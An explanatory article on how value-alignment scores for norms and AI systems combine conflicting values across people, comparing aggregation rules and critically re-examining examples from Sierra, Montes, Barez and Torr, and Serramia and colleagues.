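# Scoring value alignment when people hold different and conflicting values

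## What an alignment score measures and what it has to combine

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, value alignment is the task of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. An alignment score is a number that measures how well a system, or a rule such as a tax or a hospital policy, fits one or more values of one or more people. A hospital could use such a score to compare two ways of ordering the patients in its waiting room, and a developer could use one to compare two versions of a chatbot. But one person holds many values, which often conflict, and most systems affect many people, who disagree with one another. Somebody has to decide whether to combine all these values into one number and, if so, how.

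*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) splits the problem into a technical part, how to encode values in a machine so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative part, which values to encode and who has the right to decide. Researchers have not settled on a definition of alignment. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions were diverse and often shallow, and that some papers gave none. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that the word "aligned" is incomplete until one adds for whom, to what degree and by what standard. A score gives the degree, but people have to decide for whom and by what standard before they can calculate it.

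### A hospital triage rule

Under a rule we will call record triage, an emergency department would let software read each patient's full medical record and decide the order of treatment. Record triage is a norm, meaning a rule that changes which actions are possible or what they lead to. Its stakeholders, the groups it affects and whose values are to count, are patients, nurses and payers (the insurers and public funds that pay for care). Values, such as safety, privacy and low cost, are standards by which someone judges states of the world as better or worse. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) ties every value to a particular agent and scores, from −1 to 1, how much that agent prefers one state of the world to another with respect to that value. On that view, safety can be scored only from a particular stakeholder's perspective, such as the nurses'.

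Any alignment score for record triage starts from a table with one row for each stakeholder and one column for each value. With invented figures, from 0 (worst) to 10 (best), it might look like this:

| | Safety | Privacy | Low cost | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Nurses | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Payers | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Column mean | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The patients dislike that the software opens their whole record, and they expect to pay for it. The nurses doubt that it detects what they would notice at the bedside. The score profile is the set of nine figures before anyone combines them.

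Turning nine figures into one takes two aggregations, one over values and one over people. Each needs an aggregation rule, which is a formula that combines several scores into one. Averaging each group's row first gives 3, 6 and 9, which average 6. Averaging each value's column first gives 6, 5 and 7, which also average 6. Sierra and colleagues point out that the arithmetic mean gives the same result in either order, but that in general the order matters. Suppose the hospital combines values by taking the lowest score instead of the average, and still averages over people. If it combines values first, the lowest scores are 1, 3 and 8, which average 4. If it averages over people first, it gets 6, 5 and 7, and the lowest is 5. The results differ because the first order uses each group's lowest score, whichever value that falls on, while the second uses the value with the lowest average across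 groups.

So far every value has counted equally. A weight sets how much one value, or one person, counts. If the patients give safety a weight of 0.5, privacy 0.4 and low cost 0.1, their row comes to 3.6 instead of 3. A value system consists of one person's judgements of how each option fares on each value, together with the weights given to the values. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a value system must include: the values relevant in the context, the alternatives to choose from, the person's view of how far each alternative promotes or demotes each value, and the person's preferences among the values. Context matters because priorities shift with it. Someone who ordinarily puts freedom above safety may reverse the two during a pandemic.

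### Two sources of conflict

People can weight the same values differently, or judge the same option differently on the same value. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) represents a value system as a matrix of judgements plus a list of weights that sum to one, which makes it possible to tell whether a disagreement is about the judgements or the weights. In the paper's example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing, and rate both from 1 to 7 on power (here, control over when and where to go), tradition and safety.

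The first friend gives the private car 7 and car sharing 1 on all three values, and the fourth gives the car 1 and sharing 7. An option's total is the sum of its judgements, each multiplied by the weight of that value. These two friends' totals stay the same whatever weights they adopt, so their disagreement is entirely about judgements. The second friend gives the car 6 on power and 3 on both tradition and safety, and gives sharing 2, 5 and 5. He weights power at 0.2, tradition at 0.2 and safety at 0.6, so sharing wins by 4.4 to 3.6. With the third friend's weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the car would win by 4.5 to 3.5 on the same judgements.

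Conflicts of judgement are easy to miss because people who disagree still use the same word for the value. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, describe two people who both rank security first, one of whom wants widespread gun ownership for self-protection while the other wants strict gun control. A survey of priorities alone would show them in full agreement. Lera-Leri and colleagues mention that black shows respect at funerals in Western cultures, while white does in Asian ones. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, describe a polluting factory that brings jobs, which people can defend or oppose out of the same concern for the community. Averaging does not help much here, because neither the first nor the fourth friend is indifferent, yet the mean of their judgements is 4 for both ways of travelling, which is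 indifference.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) assumes that this second source of conflict is largely absent within one society and one domain. It calls the ordering of options on each value a "grounding", and assumes that people who grow up in the same social environment largely share groundings and differ only in how they weight the values. The assumption can be checked by measuring a grounding's coherence, which is the share of people's stated comparisons that it reproduces, averaged over people and values. A coherence of 1 means that the grounding fits every comparison. The test case is the choice of train routes, and people seem more likely to agree on what makes a trip better than on what makes a city secure.

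Both kinds of conflict appeared together in at least one real planning exercise. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) reports interviews with eleven stakeholders about a campus and its energy supply. Most gave economic performance the highest weight and the quality of stay on campus the lowest, but the weights on other objectives varied widely. The curves that turn a measured result into a score also differed considerably from person to person, so two people could disagree on how good the same result was. The sample is small, but these stakeholders also largely rejected the implications of the standard way of combining values, which is to multiply scores by weights and add them up.

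### What arithmetic the figures allow

Whether the figures in such a table can validly be averaged depends on the kind of scale they use. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the changes one can make to their numbers without losing information, and he accepted a statistic only if it remains valid under those changes.

An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, gives only an order. Any renumbering that keeps the order is equally valid. It leaves the same case at the median but can change which case is at the mean. On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal differences represent equal amounts, so it makes sense to take a mean. But the zero is a convention, so it makes no sense to call 20 degrees twice as warm as 10. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, so "twice as much" is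 meaningful. Writers on preferences often distinguish only between ordinal information, which gives the order of someone's preferences, and cardinal information, which also gives their strength.

Suppose the hospital has two further options. In mixed triage, a nurse decides and the software opens the record only in doubtful cases. In interview triage, the nurse relies on questions alone. Averaged over the three values, the patients' scores for record, mixed and interview triage are 3, 4 and 5, and the payers' scores are 9, 7 and 5. If the hospital keeps only each group's ranking, all three options have a mean rank of 2, so they tie. The mean amounts are 6, 5.5 and 5, which puts record triage ahead, because each step from record to mixed to interview triage lowers the payers' score by two points and raises the patients' by only one. Ranks omit this difference. But the amounts are useful only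 if a point for a payer equals a point for a patient, an assumption known as interpersonal comparability, which many economists and philosophers dispute.

Stevens granted that psychologists often got fruitful results by averaging ordinal data, and he thought that outlawing the practice would probably do no good. But he warned that such means are inaccurate to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Ratings from 1 to 7, like those of the four friends, are a typical doubtful case, because the step from 1 to 2 may differ in size from the step from 6 to 7.

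Practitioners face the same limits. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) is for British officials choosing between options on several criteria. It requires cardinal scores because weights are not valid without them. The totals lie on an interval scale, usually from 0 to 100, so an official can conclude that one option is closer in benefit to a second than to a third, but not that it has twice the benefit of another.

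### Mean, minimum and product

Three aggregation rules recur in this field. The mean adds the scores and divides by their number, the minimum keeps only the lowest score, and the product multiplies them all. Here they are for the hospital, with each group's scores already averaged over values, and with a fourth option in which the department treats people in order of arrival:

| | Patients | Nurses | Payers | Mean | Minimum | Product |
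|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record triage | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6.0 | 3 | 162 |
| Mixed triage | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5.7 | 4 | 168 |
| Interview triage | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 125 |
| Order of arrival | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.3 | 2 | 32 |

Record triage has the highest mean, interview triage the highest minimum and mixed triage the highest product. The mean is compensatory, which means that a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. Here the payers' 9 outweighs the patients' 3. If the mean is applied to values instead of people, low cost can make up for lost privacy. Anyone who thinks the two are incommensurable (without a common unit) will reject that. The minimum allows no compensation. The product allows some, but low scores reduce it sharply, and a single zero makes it zero.

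*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) also proposes a mean over people, for allocating donor hearts. The method elicits a vector of weights on the features of an outcome from each stakeholder, scales the vectors to the same length, and averages them. Because each person's utility is a weighted sum of the features, the utility of an outcome under the average weights equals the average of everyone's utilities, so maximising one maximises the other. This result assumes that every stakeholder's weights apply to the same description of the outcome, which excludes conflicts of judgement, and that the scaling determines how much each person's utility can count.

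The three rules also require different kinds of scale. Adding 10 to every score in the hospital's table, which an interval scale allows, leaves the order by mean unchanged, but the product now ranks record triage above mixed triage, by 3,952 to 3,808. The product therefore needs a true zero. It also fails on a scale from −1 to 1, where two strong dislikes multiply to a positive number. The minimum needs only ordinal information, but everyone's scores must lie on a common scale because it compares the patients' level with the payers'. A sum or mean over people needs comparable units instead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains.

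Nearly everyone accepts the Pareto condition, which requires that if everyone, or every value, ranks one option above another, the aggregate must do so too. All three groups rank order of arrival last, and so do all three formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this weak form from a strong one, under which an option that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone must also rank higher. The minimum fails the strong form, because if the payers' score for record triage fell from 9 to 6, the minimum would still be 3. Decision analysts apply the same idea to values when they eliminate dominated options, meaning any option that is less desirable than some other on every criterion. The Pareto condition doesn't settle the choice among the first three options, because the patients rank them in the opposite order to the payers.

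### Four positions

There are four main positions on what to do when the Pareto condition no longer settles which option is better. Sierra and colleagues score a norm by averaging how much each change it brings about in the state of the world improves things according to a given value. Practitioners of multi-criteria decision analysis, such as those at the Government Analysis Function, ask stakeholders for scores and weights, then add up the weighted scores. The economist Kenneth Arrow, and the social choice theorists who build on his theorem, hold that no method of combining preferences meets a short list of minimal conditions if it uses only each person's ranking of the options. In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024), Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues report the disagreement itself, as the probability that two randomly drawn agents hold incompatible goals on a given matter.

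## Scoring norms by the states of the world they lead to

A hospital that adopts record triage can check whether its staff follow the rule or whether the rule makes patients safer. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) calls the first norm compliance and the second value promotion, and points out that norms may fail to promote the values for which regulators introduced them. For example, staff might open every record, as the rule requires, without making patients any safer.

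Sierra and colleagues score how far norms promote values. They take the consequentialist view that a value's worth lies in the outcomes of the actions that accord with it. They treat norms as a way to encourage some behaviour and discourage other behaviour. In a footnote, they accept that consequentialism eventually commits them to commensurable values, though not to any particular aggregation rule.

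### From preferences to a score

The model consists of states, actions and transitions, and each transition leads from one state to another through an action. A norm can change the state that an action leads to. For example, when a worker receives a salary without tax, the worker's money increases by the whole salary in the new state. Under a norm that taxes income at 20%, the same action leads to a state in which the worker's money increases by 80% of the salary. Other norms forbid an action, which removes transitions from the model.

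The model represents a value as one agent's preference between two states, written Prf(s, s′), on the scale from −1 to 1 described earlier. The preference is positive if the agent prefers the new state s′ to the old state s. It should depend only on facts relevant to the value. For equality between men and women, equal pay and equal parental leave are relevant, but whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000 is not.

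A path is a chain of transitions, each starting where the previous one ended. The alignment of a norm n with a value v, for one agent, is the average preference over all transitions of all paths in the world where the norm applies:

Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over every transition of every path) ÷ (total number of transitions)

Suppose a norm allows only two paths. One has two transitions, scored 0.5 and −0.2, and the other has a single transition, scored 0.3. The norm's alignment is the average of the three scores, 0.6 ÷ 3, or 0.2. Sierra and colleagues read a positive result as alignment and a negative one as misalignment. The same tax can be aligned with equality for one person and misaligned with it for another.

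Adding up all paths soon becomes impractical, because a game with four possible outcomes per round has more than a million paths of ten rounds. Sierra and colleagues therefore recommend Monte Carlo sampling, in which one draws x random paths of l transitions each, adds up the preferences and divides by x × l. They compare two norms by subtracting the second norm's alignment from the first's. They call the difference relative alignment, and a positive difference means the first norm is better aligned.

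### The taxed prisoner's dilemma

Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players, α and β, each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Sierra and colleagues compare three norms for a repeated version of the game. One imposes no tax. A graduated tax takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, but takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. A proportional tax takes a third of every gain. The players keep these amounts, with α's first:

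| | No tax | Graduated tax | One-third tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| α cooperates, β defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| α defects, β cooperates | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

A state is the pair of totals that the players have accumulated so far. The value is equality, which people understand differently, so Sierra and colleagues give α four possible versions of it. Two quantities make their formulas easier to read. The gap is the difference between the two totals divided by the larger one, so it is 0 when the players are equal and 1 when one of them has everything. A player's growth is the share of their new total that came from the latest round. For example, a player who goes from 10 to 19 has a growth of 9/19, or 0.47.

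| Version of equality | Sierra and colleagues' description, paraphrased | Preference for the new state |
|---|---|---|
| Pure equality | More equal states are better | Old gap − new gap |
| Equality with gain | More equal states are better, but only if α's own gain is not lower | (1 − new gap) × α's growth |
| Relative gain | Higher own gain is better, but only if equality is not lower | Half of (α's growth − β's growth) |
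| Own gain | Higher own gain is better, regardless of equality | α's growth |

The formula for relative gain measures whether α's total grows faster than β's, which does not match its description. Suppose both players have 10, there is no tax, and α defects while β cooperates, leaving α with 19 and β with 10. Equality has fallen, but the preference is +0.24 because α's growth is 0.47 and β's is 0. If both cooperate instead and reach 16 each, α has gained and equality is intact, but the preference is 0. The formula for equality with gain also matches its description only loosely, because it scores the same defection +0.25.

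A short run shows how the pure version works. In the first round, β defects while α cooperates, and both cooperate in the next two rounds. Both players start with nothing, which can count as a gap of 0.

| | No tax | One-third tax | Graduated tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0 and 9, gap 1.00 | 0 and 6, gap 1.00 | 0 and 4, gap 1.00 |
| After round 2 | 6 and 15, gap 0.60 | 4 and 10, gap 0.60 | 3 and 7, gap 0.57 |
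| After round 3 | 12 and 21, gap 0.43 | 8 and 14, gap 0.43 | 6 and 10, gap 0.40 |

Without tax, the three preferences are −1, +0.40 and +0.17, and they average −0.14. The one-third tax gives the same result because it multiplies both totals by two thirds, which leaves their ratio, and therefore the gap, unchanged. This holds for every run that starts from zero, as long as the tax does not change what the players do. The graduated tax gives a slightly better average, −0.13, because it takes half of a gain of 6 and more than half of a gain of 9.

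Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 runs of ten rounds, in which the players chose at random from the actions open to them. In most settings one player could only cooperate or only defect. They report these rankings:

| α | β | Pure equality | Equality with gain | Relative gain | Own gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Random | Graduated first | Tie | Tie | No tax, then one-third, then graduated |
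| Defects | Random | Graduated first | Tie | Tie | One-third last or tied (misprint) |
| Random | Cooperates | Graduated first | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Random | Defects | Graduated first | Graduated first | Graduated first | One-third last |
| Random | Random | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |

Sierra and colleagues conclude that strong supporters of equality should favour the graduated tax. Moderate supporters have no favourite unless β always defects and so earns more than α. When both players choose at random, the researchers expect an egalitarian society in which no norm is preferable.

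Several of these rankings do not follow from the formulas if both players start with nothing. Sierra and colleagues do not give a starting point, but zero is the natural one for accumulated gains. From zero, the three norms tie on own gain. In round t, the latest gain makes up on average 1/t of α's total, whatever the size of the gains, because with random play each of the t rounds is equally likely to have brought any given gain. The only exceptions are runs in which α has so far received nothing, and these are equally common under all three norms. Relative gain is half the difference between two such averages, so the norms should always tie on it too.

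If α started with some money, larger gains would mean more growth, which would explain why no tax comes first when α always cooperates. But no tax should then also beat the one-third tax when β always cooperates, and the reported result there is a tie.

The tie under pure equality when both players choose at random is also a mistake. Random play favours neither player on average, but single runs still end unequally, and the formula scores the gap in each run. In any run that ends unequally, the graduated tax leaves a smaller gap than no tax does, unless the players made opposite choices in every round, which makes the gaps equal. It leads by about 0.004 per transition, more than its lead of about 0.003 when α always cooperates, which Sierra and colleagues count as a win. So the example supports the claim that the graduated tax suits pure equality best, and more generally than they report,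 but the rankings for the other versions are unreliable.

### Why only the start and the end count

In the three-round run without tax, the preferences add up to −0.43, which is exactly the starting gap of 0 minus the final gap of 0.43. This is no coincidence. Suppose that each state s has a worth w(s), and that the preference for a transition is the difference in worth, w(s′) − w(s). Along a path from s₀ to s₃, the sum is

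[w(s₁) − w(s₀)] + [w(s₂) − w(s₁)] + [w(s₃) − w(s₂)] = w(s₃) − w(s₀)

The worth of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, making this a telescoping sum. For sampled paths of l transitions from a common start, the alignment is therefore the average final worth minus the starting worth, divided by l.

Pure equality has this form, with the worth of a state equal to minus its gap. If the players start equal, the worth is already at its maximum, so no norm can score above 0. When α always cooperates and β chooses at random, the graduated tax scores about −0.056 and no tax about −0.059. Sierra and colleagues read a negative score as misalignment, so even the graduated tax, which ranks first, counts as misaligned with equality. A norm that kept the gap constant for ever would score 0, whether the players started perfectly equal or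 as unequal as possible. A norm that reduced the gap from 1 to 0.9 would score above 0, and so higher than one that kept the players perfectly equal.

Because of the cancellation, what people live through along the way also doesn't affect the score. If the players cooperate twice and β defects only in the third round, they again end with 12 and 21. This run gets the same score as the other, even though the players were equal for two rounds in this one and never equal after the start in the other.

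Rankings are more reliable than absolute scores. When two norms start from the same state, the worth of that state cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, so relative alignment correctly shows which norm leads to better final states. Problems arise when someone interprets the sign of a single score or compares scores from worlds that started in different states.

Sierra and colleagues suggest that states in the distant future could be given more weight. Applying such weights to transitions would have the odd effect of rewarding a norm for delaying an improvement. If the second of two transitions counts double, a path whose worth rises from 0 to 0.5 and stays there scores 0.5, while a path that stays at 0 and rises to 0.5 only at the last step scores 1.

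The other three versions of equality are not differences in worth. Under own gain, the same money counts for more when it arrives in instalments. If α goes from 10 to 20 in one round, growth is 0.5. If α goes from 10 to 15 and then to 20, the two rounds score 0.33 and 0.25, which add up to 0.58.

In *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2020) avoid the cancellation. They use the same game without taxes and start both players at zero. For equality, they score only the state that a transition reaches, using a formula based on the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. The preference is 1 when the players' totals are equal and −1 when one player has everything. Because play begins at perfect equality, they consider it more helpful to monitor the disparity that arises than to compare consecutive states. A world that stays equal scores 1 instead of 0, and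 inequality along the way lowers the average. One could also score just the final state that a norm is expected to produce.

Their results also show how little a score for one value covers. Two players who always defect are as well aligned with equality as two who always cooperate, although they earn half as much. For personal gain, Montes and Sierra assign −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 to winnings of 0, 3, 6 and 9 in a round. They look for an "alignment equilibrium", a pair of strategies where neither player can improve their own alignment by switching alone. Among players who cooperate with a fixed probability, the equilibrium for personal gain is that both always defect. Each then scores −1/3, although each would score 1/3 if both cooperated. If one player cares about gain and the other about equality, both still defect, because the player who cares about equality does best by imitating the other.

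### Averaging path by path

In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) restate the measure for Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. They average the preferences along each path and then average over the paths, whereas Sierra and colleagues pool all transitions. The two methods agree if all paths have the same length. Otherwise, Barez and Torr's method gives short paths more weight. For example, if one path has a single transition scored −0.8 and another has four transitions each scored 0, pooling gives −0.16 and averaging path by path gives −0.4.

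Barez and Torr give the example of a self-driving car that can be in one of three states, safe, unsafe or accident, and can drive slowly or fast. The value is safety, so moving from safe to unsafe scores −0.2 and from unsafe to accident −0.4. Under the norm "always drive slow", the car stays safe and scores 0. Under "drive fast when safe", they count four possible paths and report an average score of around −0.22.

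They give only one of the four paths, from safe through unsafe to accident, which averages −0.3. One set of four that comes close is safe to safe (0), safe to unsafe (−0.2), unsafe to accident (−0.4) and the full path from safe to accident (−0.3), which average −0.225. Pooling the same transitions would give −0.24. This set is a guess, and it fits the norm badly. In their model, the car stays safe only by driving slowly, which the norm seems to rule out, and reaches an accident only by driving fast while already unsafe, which the norm does not require.

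Barez and Torr give probabilities for the transitions, such as 0.9 for staying safe when driving slowly, but do not use them, because their formula treats all paths as equally likely. They do not say where the remaining 0.1 leads. If it led to the unsafe state, driving slowly would score below 0. In one passage they state that a positive number means the first of two states is preferred, which would make −0.22 a good result, but their example follows the opposite convention, used by Sierra and colleagues.

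The preferences in this example are differences in worth, with an accident 0.6 below safety, so the intermediate states of each path cancel here too. A car that stays safe for 98 transitions and then passes through the unsafe state to an accident scores −0.6 ÷ 100, or −0.006. A car that starts in an accident and stays there scores 0, the same as one that is always safe. An average per transition is a poor choice for a value such as safety, where one terrible event matters more than a long uneventful record. Barez and Torr acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their formalism empirically.

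### Taking a norm's support for a value as given

The measures so far need a model of the world detailed enough to simulate. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that does not. The policymaker states directly how far each candidate norm supports each value, from −1 (totally demotes it) to 1 (totally promotes it). The policymaker then ranks the values, as far as possible, and states which norms conflict or overlap. A computer uses this information to select the best set of compatible norms.

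The selection first turns the ranking of values into numbers. Each value gets a random number between 0 and 1, plus the numbers of the values directly below it. To calculate a norm's utility, the computer multiplies the norm's support for each value by that value's number and adds the results. The utility of a set is the sum of its norms' utilities. The computer can also consider how many of the candidate norms a set represents and how much it costs. Standard software handled 1,000 norms in seconds and 5,000 in a few minutes, which is enough for a public consultation like those on the French site Parlement et Citoyens, whose first 11 consultations produced 1,411 proposals.

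Serramia and colleagues use a small example about border control in which society ranks free movement above safety. One norm lets all passengers cross without formalities, and the others require some or all passengers to register a passport or fill in a form. The first norm has a support of 1 for free movement and −1 for safety, and the others have −1 for free movement and 1 for safety. If the random numbers are both 0.5, safety is worth 0.5 and free movement is worth 1. The first norm then has a utility of 0.5, and each of the others has a utility of −0.5.

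The best set should therefore be free crossing alone. But Serramia and colleagues report two equally good solutions, free crossing plus a form for locals and free crossing plus a form for visitors, each with a total utility of 0. Their answer would be correct if demotion did not count, because each form would then add 0.5 for safety and subtract nothing for free movement. The difference matters in practice because their answer introduces a form that goes against the stated preferences.

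In a later paper, *Value-aligned AI*, three of these researchers, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, criticise their own method. They write that the degrees of support are difficult to find and can bias the selection. They also object to adding utilities, because many mediocre norms can outscore one useful norm. If the most important value is worth 3 and a minor value is worth 1, four norms that fully support the minor value outscore one that fully supports the important value, by 4 to 3. They now prefer a qualitative method, in which the policymaker uses labels instead of numbers and the computer compares norms on the most preferred values first. No number of minor benefits can then make up for a loss on the most important value, which many people will find too strict.

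Sierra and colleagues' measure applies all the norms in a set to the world at once and scores the result, so its score can reflect that two taxes, each harmless alone, together leave someone with nothing. Serramia and colleagues' method adds up separate degrees of support, so it can't account for this unless the policymaker has already marked the two taxes as incompatible. However, it can handle thousands of proposals for which nobody has a simulation.

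### Grounding values in checkable properties

Both approaches require someone to supply numbers first, either preferences over states or degrees of support. Sierra and colleagues propose that a preference should depend on how far the old and new states satisfy the properties relevant to the value, but they leave to future work how to measure this and turn it into a preference.

Osman and d'Inverno (2023), two members of that research community, later took up part of the task in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*. They represent a value as a taxonomy, with an abstract concept at the top, more specific concepts below it, and properties that a computer can check at the bottom. Their example is fairness in uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers wanted to keep out members who ask for help but never offer it, so they understood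 fairness as balanced give and take. The app can check this by comparing the number of times a member asks for help to the number of times they offer it, or to the number of times others choose them to help.

A community that supports older people rejected this definition because its older members mostly ask for help without volunteering. The community instead saw fairness as dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The same record of requests and offers could therefore score well for one community and badly for the other. The taxonomy helps people see such a disagreement and gives them something definite to discuss, but they still have to decide which property expresses their value.

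Osman and d'Inverno also give each concept an importance, from −1 to 1 in their example. The importance of a general concept must be an average of the importances of the more specific concepts below it, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of them. Their properties can describe actions as well as outcomes, for example that lying is never acceptable. This lets them represent the values of people who care about both the result and how it comes about.

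Another option is to learn the numbers from people. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value alignment function, which scores each option or situation by how well it fits a value. The two techniques in its title infer such functions from people's comparisons and from their behaviour, so the policymaker doesn't have to invent degrees of support. But however accurate the learned numbers are, if someone uses the differences between them as preferences over transitions, the intermediate states of every path cancel as before.

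### Open questions about behaviour and aggregation

Sierra and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that all transitions are equally probable, but acknowledge that this is untrue. Norms make some states more likely than others, and agents do not choose their actions at random. They suggest giving less weight to improbable paths when the probabilities are known.

In the tax example, mutual cooperation brings each player 6 without tax, and mutual defection brings 3. Under the graduated tax both bring 3, so the players no longer gain by cooperating with each other. Taxes usually change behaviour, and Sierra and colleagues describe norms as incentives, but their simulated players choose at random whatever the tax. The score therefore reflects how the tax changes the distribution of a given set of gains, but not how it would change the players' behaviour. It also leaves out how much the tax takes,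 which is 4 of the 9 that the two players together earn in an average round.

It is also an open question how to combine preferences over several values or several people. Sierra and colleagues leave the choice of function to future work. Even if everyone's preferences range from −1 to 1, a preference of 0.5 may not mean the same for each person.

They end with three questions for further research, each about what maximises alignment. One is the practical question of which set of norms is best aligned with a group's values. Montes and Sierra later developed a general method for finding such norms automatically, in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*. Another is which agents are best aligned with a given set of norms. The answer is trivial if alignment is averaged over people, because the highest average always belongs to the single most satisfied person,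 or to several who tie.

The last question is how best to combine people's preferences, where the best function is defined as the one that yields the highest alignment. By that definition, taking the most favourable opinion in the group would always score at least as high as taking the mean, and the mean at least as high as the minimum. A government could then improve its score by changing the formula without changing the tax. The choice of aggregation rule therefore needs some justification other than the score it produces.

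## Two values in one simulated tax system

Sierra and colleagues left open how to combine several values. In 2022, Montes and Sierra tried combining two. Their study is the fullest test so far of scoring norms by the states they lead to. They simulated a society that collects and redistributes taxes, and had a computer search for the norms best aligned with equality, with fairness, and with both.

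### How the simulation works

The society has 200 agents, who start with random amounts of money between 0 and 100. Ten of them are evaders, who always try to avoid paying tax. At every step, the simulation ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five segments of 40. Four norms determine what happens next:

- The tax norm sets the share of their wealth that members of each segment pay into a common fund.
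- The redistribution norm sets the share of the fund that each segment receives, after the fund has grown by 5%. The members of a segment, evaders included, split its share equally.
- The detection norm sets the probability of catching an evader, which can be at most 50%.
- The fine norm sets how much a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

Together the norms have twelve adjustable numbers. Montes and Sierra score only the final state of each path, whereas Sierra and colleagues average over every transition. The alignment of a set of norms with a value is the score, from −1 to 1, that the final state is expected to get on that value. They estimate this from 500 random ten-step paths.

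Equality again depends on the Gini index, which is 0 at perfect equality. The equality score is 1 − 2 × the index. Fairness means that evaders end up poor. The fairness score is twice the share of evaders who are in the poorest segment, minus 1, so it is 0 when half of them are there and 1 when all are.

The search uses a genetic algorithm that starts with 100 random sets of norms. In each round, it mixes the numbers of well-aligned sets to produce new ones and carries over the best five to the next round. It stops after 500 rounds, after 50 rounds without improvement, or as soon as a set scores above 0.9. Montes and Sierra call the results optimal, but a search that stops at 0.9 may miss better norms.

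### Four sets of norms

Montes and Sierra ran four searches. Two of them maximised equality alone and fairness alone, and reached 0.95 and 0.93. Another maximised the product of the two scores, and the last maximised whichever of the two alignments was lower. The searches produced these norms, with segments in order from poorest to richest:

| Norms | Tax rates (%) | Shares of the fund (%) | Detection | Fine |
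|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality norms | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% |
| Fairness norms | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% |
| Product norms | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% |
| Maximin norms | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45% | 85% |

The equality norms set similar tax rates for everyone and pay out similar amounts. If all taxpayers paid exactly 27% and received equal payments, the wealth gap between any two of them would shrink by 27% at every step, leaving about 4% of it after ten steps. But undetected evaders keep their money and still receive their payments, and most evaders end up among the richest agents.

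Under the fairness norms, hardly any money enters or leaves the poorest segment, so evaders who fall into it stay there. The upper segments, where undetected evaders gather, pay tax rates of up to 72%, and much of that money goes to the middle. The norms also hurt law-abiding agents. The poorest segment has 40 places and there are only ten evaders, so it always contains at least 30 law-abiding agents, whom the fairness score does not count.

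The maximin norms have the highest fine and a detection rate as high as any, yet they score lower on fairness than the product norms, which catch only 31% of evaders at each step. They also split the society into two groups, which a single figure for equality doesn't show. One group has wealth above about 50, and the other, which includes all the evaders, has wealth below that.

### The winner depends on the formula

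Montes and Sierra define two or more values as compatible to degree d under a set of norms if the norms' alignment with each value is at least d. The highest such degree is the lowest of the alignments. For example, equality and fairness are compatible to degree 0.71 under the product norms, but only to degree −0.28 under the equality norms.

This table compares the four sets of norms with a society that has no taxes, where everyone keeps their initial wealth. The figures for the product come from Montes and Sierra.

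| | Equality | Fairness | Mean | Minimum | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality norms | 0.95 | −0.28 | 0.335 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness norms | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.765 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Product norms | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.795 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Maximin norms | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.740 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| No taxes | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.125 | −0.59 | −0.22 |

The product norms rank first by both the mean and the product. The maximin norms rank first by the minimum but third by the mean, behind the product and fairness norms. Moving from the maximin norms to the product norms raises the share of evaders in the poorest segment from 87% to 94% and the Gini index from 0.13 to 0.145. Whether that change is an improvement depends on how much one cares about each value, which the simulation can't determine. No one searched for the norms with the highest mean, so other norms might have a higher mean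 than all four.

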